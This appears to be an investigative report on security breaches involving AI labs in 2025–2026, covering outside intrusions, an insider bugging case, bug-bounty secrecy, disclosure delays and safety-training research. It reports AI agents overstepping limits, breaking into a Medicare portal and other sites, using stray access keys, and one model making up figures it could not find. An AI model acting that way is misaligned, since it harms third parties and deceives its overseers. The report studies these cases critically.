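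Hackers had reportedly stolen about four terabytes of data earlier from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that information from that theft also helped the group find the model, and that Mercor's attackers had benefited from a compromised open-source tool. Meta, another Mercor customer, paused its contracts. Anthropic could have been exposed through this chain of suppliers even with excellent security on its own network.

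Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that it learned of the problem from Bloomberg. It added that it had no evidence of activity beyond the contractor's environment, but the group wanted the model and got it in that environment. The group reportedly stuck to simple jobs such as building websites, partly to avoid attention, and someone with worse intentions could have done the same until they were ready to act.

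### Hacktron at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code repository. They started at the company's public help forum and then took over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they proposed a harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped and told OpenAI. They say they didn't study or download any code.

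OpenAI fixed the flaw within about 14 hours of hearing about it and paid $6,500, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. Hacktron published its account on 18 September, 55 days after the breach. OpenAI confirmed it, thanked the researchers and said it had restricted what a forum login could do. Its statement did not indicate that its own monitoring had detected anything before the researchers reported the flaw.

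The researchers used Anthropic's models for the hardest part. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI'daki güvenlik açığı, Claude ile keşfedildi* reports that they first tried a version of Claude Opus 4.8 reserved for qualified security experts, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced a working attack. Hacktron's technology chief, Mohan Pedhapati, doubted that the team was as capable as Chinese state hackers and described it as three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions.

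The whole operation took less than three days and under $3,000 in model fees, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). On RAND's scale of attackers, that budget falls between an amateur ($1,000) and a lone professional ($10,000). The comparison slightly understates the resources used, since the fees don't include the researchers' time or years of training. Even so, what a few thousand dollars can buy has clearly changed since RAND published its scale in 2024.

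### Cathedral at Anthropic

Cathedral is a start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting service. Its researchers spent a few days trying to break into Anthropic and failed. They then had AI agents target third-party business software that Anthropic uses, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* lists what they reached, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

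Cathedral told Anthropic about the intrusion in early October. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October, according to 24 часа's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, and Anthropic confirmed the intrusion. The company said the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their makers had fixed the vulnerabilities, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

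The companies disagree about almost everything else. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's article, Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the bug bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both could be right, because a researcher can look at very little data and still not report everything they did. An incomplete report is a problem for the victim, which can't rule out damage from actions it doesn't know about.

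Each side also had something to gain from its version. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government and had contracts with three federal agencies. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, is a better guide to the severity. He read the findings, called them serious, and thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic manages outside software, though he also described such connections as an acute problem for the whole industry.

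Anthropic said its systems had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the report arrived, which means some went unflagged. It also said it shut off access "the same day", but it is unclear whether that was the day of the alert or the day of the report. If it was the day of the alert, the monitoring worked much as it should. If it was the day of the report, the intruders kept their access even though staff had an alert, as happened at OpenAI in June.

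РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that an Anthropic developer publicly resigned in September, complaining that the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary office messaging tools. Cathedral's agents later reached such messages on Slack, in which staff discussed the company's most advanced models.

### The recorded meetings at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. The company used its own models to trace the device's origin, installed a camera and called the FBI. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, an Associated Press report, describes footage of an engineer entering the room and checking the hiding place. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The case became public on 13 October, when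 prosecutors brought it to court. OpenAI had good reason to keep quiet for those two weeks, since an announcement would have warned the suspect.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, a judge granted bail on 24 November and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January.

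OpenAI seems to have caught the device two days after the engineer allegedly planted it, but the recording had probably been going on for longer. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors described dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of which discussed possible trade secrets. They said the engineer appeared to have uploaded some of them to Dropbox, a file-sharing service (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that the engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The statements are compatible, because possessing secret material is easier to prove than stealing it for someone's benefit.

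Prosecutors also say the engineer was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, while the defence denies any covert ties. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the engineer repeatedly asked Codex about the company's meetings with Saudi officials and a Saudi AI company. If so, a lab's internal assistant can help a dishonest employee unless it checks what each person is allowed to see.

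### Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate this list partly because journalists watch them most closely. The other big American labs have had trouble too.

In Google's best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to personal accounts between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese AI start-ups. The files covered the data centres where Google trains its models. An alert in December 2023, some 19 months after the first uploads, led to an internal investigation, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Ding's arrest in March 2024 made the case public. Google told Engadget that it had "strict safeguards" against such theft and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement (*A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly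 stealing AI secrets*). The US Department of Justice later raised the charges to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

Google did better in another case involving phone processors. Its security systems detected an engineer's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023, L'Orient Today reports. Prosecutors have since charged her and two others with stealing hundreds of files.

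In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it kept sharing the model with researchers. The leak did Meta little lasting harm because it gave away the weights of the next version. A lab whose business depends on keeping its weights secret could not undo a leak like this.

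The 2025 leak at xAI, like the one at Anthropic's contractor, was a leak of access. An xAI employee left a key to the company's private models in a public code repository. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report it through the bug bounty. The journalist Brian Krebs then made the case public.

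| Case | What got out or was within reach | Who found it | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messaging, 2023 | Staff discussions of technology | Not disclosed | The New York Times |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Forum users | Forum users |
| Google insider, 2022–23 | Files on AI data centres | Google | Prosecutors |
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Chats and secret keys | Wiz | Wiz |
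| xAI key, 2025 | Use of private models | GitGuardian | Brian Krebs |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | OpenAI customers' contact details | Mixpanel | OpenAI |
| Mythos drafts, 2026 | Unpublished announcements | Fortune | Fortune |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Apparently Bloomberg | Bloomberg |
| Hacktron, 2026 | OpenAI's code repository | Hacktron | Hacktron |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Anthropic's business systems | Cathedral, and in part Anthropic | The Washington Post |
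| Recorded meetings, 2026 | Talks on research and partnerships | OpenAI | Prosecutors |

A lab was the first to tell the public in only one of these 11 cases, but that count makes the labs look more secretive than the cases justify. In the two prosecutions, the lab went to the FBI and had to wait before telling the public. In several other cases, the lab learned of the problem from the people about to publish it. The clearest example of a lab that knew about an intrusion and decided not to tell the public is the oldest case, from 2023, though other intrusions may have stayed secret.

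### What bug bounties keep private

In a bug bounty, a company agrees to pay researchers for reporting flaws and not to treat them as criminals, provided they test only certain systems and keep quiet until the flaw is fixed. OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023 with a top reward of $20,000 and what Fortune (2023) called a very strict code for where researchers could look. Its rules asked them to keep a flaw confidential until the company approved publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that OpenAI later raised the top reward to $100,000.

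Typical rewards are much smaller. When OpenAI added a second programme for safety problems in 2026, it had paid for 417 bugs through its security bounty, with a recent average of about $591, according to DIGIT. Hacktron's $6,500 reward for finding a route into the company's private code was 11 times that average, but only 6.5% of the maximum. According to InfoCity, OpenAI paid only for the flaw in its sign-in system because the forum was outside the programme's scope. Attackers ignore such limits, so excluding the forum gives researchers less reason to look for flaws that attackers could use.

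After model fees, Hacktron's three researchers had about $3,500 to share. The publicity was probably worth more to them, since a security firm that has broken into OpenAI can win customers more easily. Cathedral had the same incentive. This incentive skews what the public hears towards dramatic break-ins by companies with something to sell, while most of the 417 smaller finds attract no attention.

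Some individual reports do appear, such as Uzonyi's *URGENT* (2026), which describes a flaw that exposed one ChatGPT user's data to another. The flaw received the highest priority and a $2,000 reward on OpenAI's bounty platform, which lists it as fixed. Uzonyi says this came only after the company had reopened the reports, and alleges a failure in how staff first assessed them. Part of the difficulty was specific to AI. When a chatbot produces what looks like a stranger's medical record, a busy reviewer may assume the model made it up, even if the record is real.

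Secrecy is tightest in biology. OpenAI pays for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous biology questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July the company made the programme permanent and private and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Keeping a working jailbreak secret is sensible, but the agreement also covers whether anyone has found one, which OpenAI could reveal without helping an attacker. Until it does, outsiders can't infer anything about the safeguard's strength from participants' silence.

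OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other companies' software than it gives people who find flaws in its own. Under its policy on such reports, it will generally not take part in bug bounties and may depart from the other company's procedure at its own discretion. Refusing rewards is reasonable for a firm of its size, but it also means that OpenAI avoids confidentiality terms like those it sets for others.

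### How far the law protects outside researchers

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. It has no general exception for research. A bug bounty helps researchers because its rules serve as the authorisation, and companies that run bounties usually promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. OpenAI invites reports from "hackers acting in good faith".

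A researcher's legal protection depends on following the company's rules, and the company is also the first to judge whether someone broke them. Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral withheld part of its activity could affect more than a reward, because a researcher who breaks the rules may lose the permission that made the work legal. A well-connected start-up can bear that risk more easily than a student can.

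Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A later administration can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A lab also can't give permission on behalf of its suppliers. Hacktron went through forum software from another company, Discourse, and Cathedral went through several vendors' products, so both relied on the goodwill of businesses that hadn't necessarily invited them. Researchers are therefore least protected when they test suppliers' products, which is also where they are most likely to find something, since many recent ways into the labs have run through suppliers.

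A lab can also close the accounts of people who test its model's behaviour if they break its terms of use, which ends their research without a court case. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some of this work, including attacks on AI agents that act for a user, but according to SecurityWeek it pays at most $7,500 and OpenAI decides the amount.

### What "no weights were taken" leaves out

After its engineer was arrested, OpenAI said it had "no indications" of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. Anthropic gave a similar assurance after Cathedral's entry. These statements are useful because they address model weights, which people are right to ask about first. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and many of the labs' security promises centre on them.

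But OpenAI's list didn't include conversations, which the engineer allegedly recorded, so its statement could be accurate and still omit the main loss. Meetings in the room covered technical research, product plans, strategy and partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. RAND had warned of leaks through overheard conversation. Six weeks after OpenAI's statement, prosecutors said many of the recordings might contain trade secrets.

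The Mythos case shows a different gap, because the Discord group could use the model without having its weights. Anthropic can cancel a login, but access until then might have been enough for someone who wanted a few weeks of expert hacking.

An intruder can also alter a lab's systems without stealing anything. Hacktron's researchers proposed an edit to OpenAI's code, but they didn't show that they could have altered a product, because companies normally have a second engineer approve such edits. Still, an attacker posing as a trusted employee would have a fair chance of getting a small, plausible change approved. To rule this out, a lab has to check what the intruder altered as well as what they took.

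Finally, the reliability of a "no indications" statement depends on how well the lab looked. A lab with complete records of every copy of its weights can be confident that nobody took them, but a lab with patchy records can truthfully make the same statement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's assurances would be much easier to judge if the companies said which systems they had checked, how far back the records went, and whether the intruder could have deleted any of those records.

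## How soon and how fully the labs tell those affected

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website. In July, Anthropic sent notices to three organisations within about four days of finding evidence that its models had broken into them, though it had trouble reaching one. For most other incidents, outsiders can't work out how long the lab took, because they don't know when it understood what had happened.

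### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that such questions train a model to find and interpret public statistics. The task wasn't a hacking test. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products.

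It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run its own commands on the server and retrieved internal files.

The best record of what followed is a set of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team searched old records after the Hugging Face breach and had written up the incident internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

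The dates that officials announced, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but they mix US and Australian time. In either country's time, the gap is 83 days. Detection took at most 54 of those days and notification at least 29. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) says OpenAI became aware on 11 August, which is probably the same detection date in US time. OpenAI's apology says only "mid-August", which could mean a delay of about three to four weeks.

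OpenAI's email went to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and found the message about 35 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, by then 24 September in Canberra and 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 of those days and the Australian government for the other 14. The government also wanted to control the timing. The tabled messages show its staff worrying that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

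The harm was small compared with earlier Australian breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including one in 2022 that exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. OpenAI and the government both said the agent reached no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Ministers were angry about how long OpenAI took to report the breach and which mailbox it used. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed the breach.

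### What OpenAI did with the extra month

OpenAI explained that it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. It conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

Getting the facts right is a fair reason to delay disclosure if the disclosure is then accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's apology of 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, in the passage that Gibson reproduces. The mistake was serious because an agency that believes nobody took its credentials has less reason to replace them. OpenAI may have found the credentials only after it wrote the email, but in that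 case the month's wait had not produced the full account that was supposed to justify it. A short warning in August, with corrections later, would have helped Services Australia more.

The email also described the problem as a "security vulnerability". A vulnerability report normally warns of a possible break-in, but this break-in had already happened. The email looks like a notice of the kind covered by OpenAI's policy, in place since 2025, for reporting flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Services Australia's staff spent the first working days checking that the flaw was real. According to KBIA, the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

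OpenAI had an easier way to tell Marles about the breach. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that Sam Altman met him in person on 1 September and didn't mention it. By then OpenAI's security team had known for about 20 days. Altman may not have known, which would suggest that the company was handling a break-in at a foreign government as routine security work. The same article reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email. People checked the final version, so the use of AI matters less than what the email said and where they sent it.

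On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company has learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI deserves some credit for telling a victim something the victim didn't know, as Anthropic had done in July. But OpenAI probably faced a higher chance of exposure than Anthropic had, because by September journalists were already hearing from OpenAI employees about other incidents.

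### Failed attempts and public data

OpenAI's apology covers three other Australian sites. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system for survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear whether that information should have been accessible. In New South Wales, a model obtained configuration details and logs from a public crime-mapping tool. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

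TechSpot reports that Marles had said a few days earlier that all three cases involved normal access to public information. Using a stray key or trying to bypass access controls hardly seems normal, though Marles may not have had those details yet.

OpenAI told The Record that the Institute's case fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That threshold seems to depend mostly on what a model obtained and little on what it attempted. This is sensible for a patient worried about privacy, but a website's owner still has reason to know about a failed break-in, since the next model may be better at breaking in.

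OpenAI's statement about US government sites has the same gap. In late September the company confirmed a New York Times report that its agents had accessed federal agency websites, and said the agents had retrieved only publicly available information. Smalley and Greig add that agents tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from their trainers. OpenAI's statement can be accurate about the Department of Education too, because the failed attempt would not have retrieved any private information.

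Another Australian case emerged on 2 October, days after the apology. A model had queried a New South Wales parks service in a way that produced summary fire statistics the service doesn't offer the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). OpenAI said the results it had reviewed contained no personal information. State officials believe the query happened in June. If so, between 93 and 122 days passed before OpenAI told them on 1 October. It is unknown how long OpenAI took to detect the query and how long it then waited to notify them.

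Notifying users is harder still in the case of the 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents posted on image-hosting sites. Khaleej Times reports that the users had allowed OpenAI to train models on their data, that the links were not publicly listed, and that the hosts had taken down most of the images. OpenAI said it had put the data through a privacy filter and could no longer link it to the original users. If so, it can't notify them directly, and a public announcement is the only notice they will get. But a photograph can identify the person in it even without an account name. When the news agency AFP asked whether the images showed identifiable people or contained sensitive data, OpenAI didn't specify.

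### What the labs have promised

OpenAI's disclosure framework of 16 September followed a case that it had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German developers' wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Fortune reports that OpenAI denied that company lawyers had pressured them, but the employees had accused executives, not lawyers. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

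OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* aims to make the company's disclosures more systematic. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", partly because it often waited until it had several cases to report together. It now intends to publish reports even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour they describe.

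The framework's deadlines of six and 12 business days are for publication, though, not for telling victims. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says that cases which may require notifying a third party go on a "slow track" with no deadline. OpenAI published the framework six days after emailing Services Australia, and did not include the Medicare breach among the six cases released with it. That omission is defensible, since the agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before.

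The six cases show how far OpenAI has to improve. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so publication took 114, 69 and 38 days. The shortest delay was 27 business days, more than double the new limit for a case that needs minor investigation. OpenAI found these cases before the limit existed, so the delays did not break a commitment.

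One of the May cases resembles what happened in Australia. A model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key, used it without permission, and then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. OpenAI discovered this 24 days before a model searching for other public statistics broke into the Medicare portal. It is unclear from the sources whether the same model was involved. Under the new 12-day limit, a report on the California case would have come out by about 10 June, eight days before the break-in. The report might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given staff a reason to check what else their models were doing when a routine search failed.

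Kwon's commitments at the Sydney hearing went beyond those in the framework. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic's notices in July fit that promise, although the company has not named the organisations its models entered.

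What a promise of immediate notice requires also depends on which event makes notice due. If a lab must warn people as soon as an engineer sees a suspicious record, some warnings will turn out to be wrong. If notice is due only when the investigation ends, OpenAI could have kept the promise and still sent the Medicare email in September.

No common standard determines how soon or how fully labs tell those affected, though OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot have also reported incidents months after they happened.

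### The main cases compared

The table covers incidents in which people or organisations outside the lab had data or systems at stake.

| Case | Who found it | Detection delay | Notification delay | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Wiz | Unknown | Unknown | Wiz |
| Mixpanel theft, 2025 | Mixpanel | Unknown | 16 days, from Mixpanel to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's January case, 2026 | Anthropic | At least 6 months | Unknown | Anthropic |
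| Anthropic's three cases from April 2026 | Anthropic | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3–4 days | Anthropic |
| German wiki, 2026 | Outside researchers; OpenAI staff reportedly knew | Unknown | Unknown | The researchers and Reuters |
| Google's three cases, May 2026 | Irregular | About 8–13 weeks | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | Australia's prime minister |
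| NSW fire statistics, June 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days | Under 1 day | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test, 2026 | Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Meta model in Irregular's test, 2026 | Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | The Information |
| ChatGPT users' images, 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
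| US government sites, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The New York Times |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Cathedral, and in part Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | The Washington Post |

Only four of the 14 notification delays are known, and one of those is a supplier's, which leaves three for the labs themselves. In two of the three, nearly all the lost time passed before the lab detected the incident. Even if Anthropic had written to the victims within an hour of finding the evidence, they would still have heard about three months late. In the third, the Medicare case, notification made up about 35% of the delay (29 of 83 days), and OpenAI could have avoided most of those 29 days by sending a short email in August.

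The Hugging Face figure is the best in the table, but it leaves out the owners of four accounts on other services that the agents had used. OpenAI first mentioned those accounts a week after its original statement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The figure also relies on OpenAI's word that it recognised its role on 20 July. Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm the breach. If OpenAI's date is right, it didn't know of its role for four of those days. METR's review didn't settle whether the date is right. Senator Josh Hawley has demanded documents from the company about the incident, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

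Outsiders published first in eight cases and a lab did in five. The eight cases aren't equally strong evidence of concealment. Hugging Face spoke first because it was the victim and OpenAI didn't yet know who the intruder was. OpenAI told Services Australia 14 days before Albanese's announcement, and leaving the announcement to the victim is a normal courtesy. Google's break-ins and the German wiki are stronger evidence of concealment, because people at the lab already knew and the public heard from the press.

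Ordinary companies can also take weeks to disclose a breach. Cyprus Mail's list includes Origin Energy, Australia's largest electricity and gas supplier, which in August 2026 disclosed a late-July breach that had exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000 current and former customers. Origin took at most about six weeks to announce the breach, less than half of the Medicare portal's 97 days. One company is a poor benchmark, and Origin had a strong reason to hurry because its customers' money was at risk. But OpenAI had its own records of what the intruder did, an advantage most breached companies don't have.

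### Why searching makes a lab look worse

The table includes only incidents that were found and made public. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, far more than appear in the table. Some of those incidents may have been trivial, and some of the organisations may prefer to keep quiet. Other incidents may not have surfaced yet. A few weeks after the Hugging Face announcement, a reporter asked Altman whether OpenAI could have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. When the reporter asked whether the company was looking into them, Altman said "Thank you" and moved on.

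OpenAI has since been conducting a review that goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Every incident it finds adds to the company's record, while a lab that doesn't conduct such a review saves the money and avoids the bad publicity.

Searching old records can also make a lab look slower to detect break-ins. Suppose a lab's live monitoring catches two break-ins after five days each, and a search of its old records then finds four more from 100 days earlier. Its average detection delay rises from 5 days to 68. A second lab with the same six break-ins and the same monitoring, but no search, would report two incidents and an average delay of 5 days. It would look three times as safe and nearly 14 times as fast because it never found the other four.

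A lab's clean record therefore means little unless the lab explains how it searched for incidents. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". That carries some weight because the company has described a search of about 481 million transcripts, though its first, smaller search missed a break-in. xAI does not appear in the table, which may mean that its models stayed within bounds or that nobody went through the records.

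## Whether safety is trained into the model or added before release

Labs train some protections into a model and add others around it at release. Trained-in protections remain if someone copies the weights, while a classifier screens only the requests that pass through the lab's servers. Still, the best classifiers now hold up well against skilled testers, whereas some training methods have proved shallow, and Moonshot's attempt to train hacking skill out of a model removed only a little of it.

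### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model can't reproduce facts that were missing from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full dataset and others on versions without documents about the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

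The filter searched each document for a list of technical terms, and about 92% of the documents contained too few to need a closer look. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a less strict version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents so that ordinary biology could stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

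The models were tested with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that is closely related to weapons work. The test had to be cleaned up first, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects didn't suffer.

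The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, as someone who stole the weights might do. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps. Protections that other researchers had added after the main training usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive the release or theft of the weights, but it has limits. Retraining used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so an attacker with more resources might get further. The models were far smaller than frontier ones, and the questions tested facts rather than laboratory skill. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Adding a later safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics helped where filtering was weak, but no combination resisted every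 attack.

Several frontier labs had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filtering had worked.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

Moonshot, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' weights, gave more detail in October 2026. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it also tested a version trained without those cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house hacking test:

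| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

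The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But the uncut version had gained 57 points on K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. Maier calls the effect modest and points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

Filtering had a much larger effect in the biology experiments, probably for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, while Moonshot AI filtered later stages, namely a middle phase of training and the practice tasks that followed. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it would have kept much of what K3 had already learned. Second, the subjects differ. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that understands how software works can often figure out how it breaks. The test also supplied the source code and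 a hint, so it depended more on reasoning than on memorised facts.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a goal that depends on what rivals have released. By that standard, the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability made a difference, since they moved its score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. But under the same standard, Moonshot could release a more dangerous model each time a rival does, and the scores come from Moonshot's own test.

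Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison. Requiring it would be useful because a lab can truthfully say it filtered its data even if the filtering had almost no effect.

### Teaching good conduct before the model becomes an assistant

Filtering mainly defends against people who would misuse a model. It does little to stop a model from breaking into a company's systems unprompted, because that depends more on general technical skill and poor judgement than on restricted knowledge.

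In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' judgement during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They added invented articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, behaves well and explains why. These made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then gave the models questions that each offered two actions, one acceptable and one that would suit a model seeking power or trying to avoid shutdown.

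A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, from sources the researchers hadn't used to write the examples. Adding stories about badly behaved AI raised the rate on the first set from 45% to 51% but had no effect on the second.

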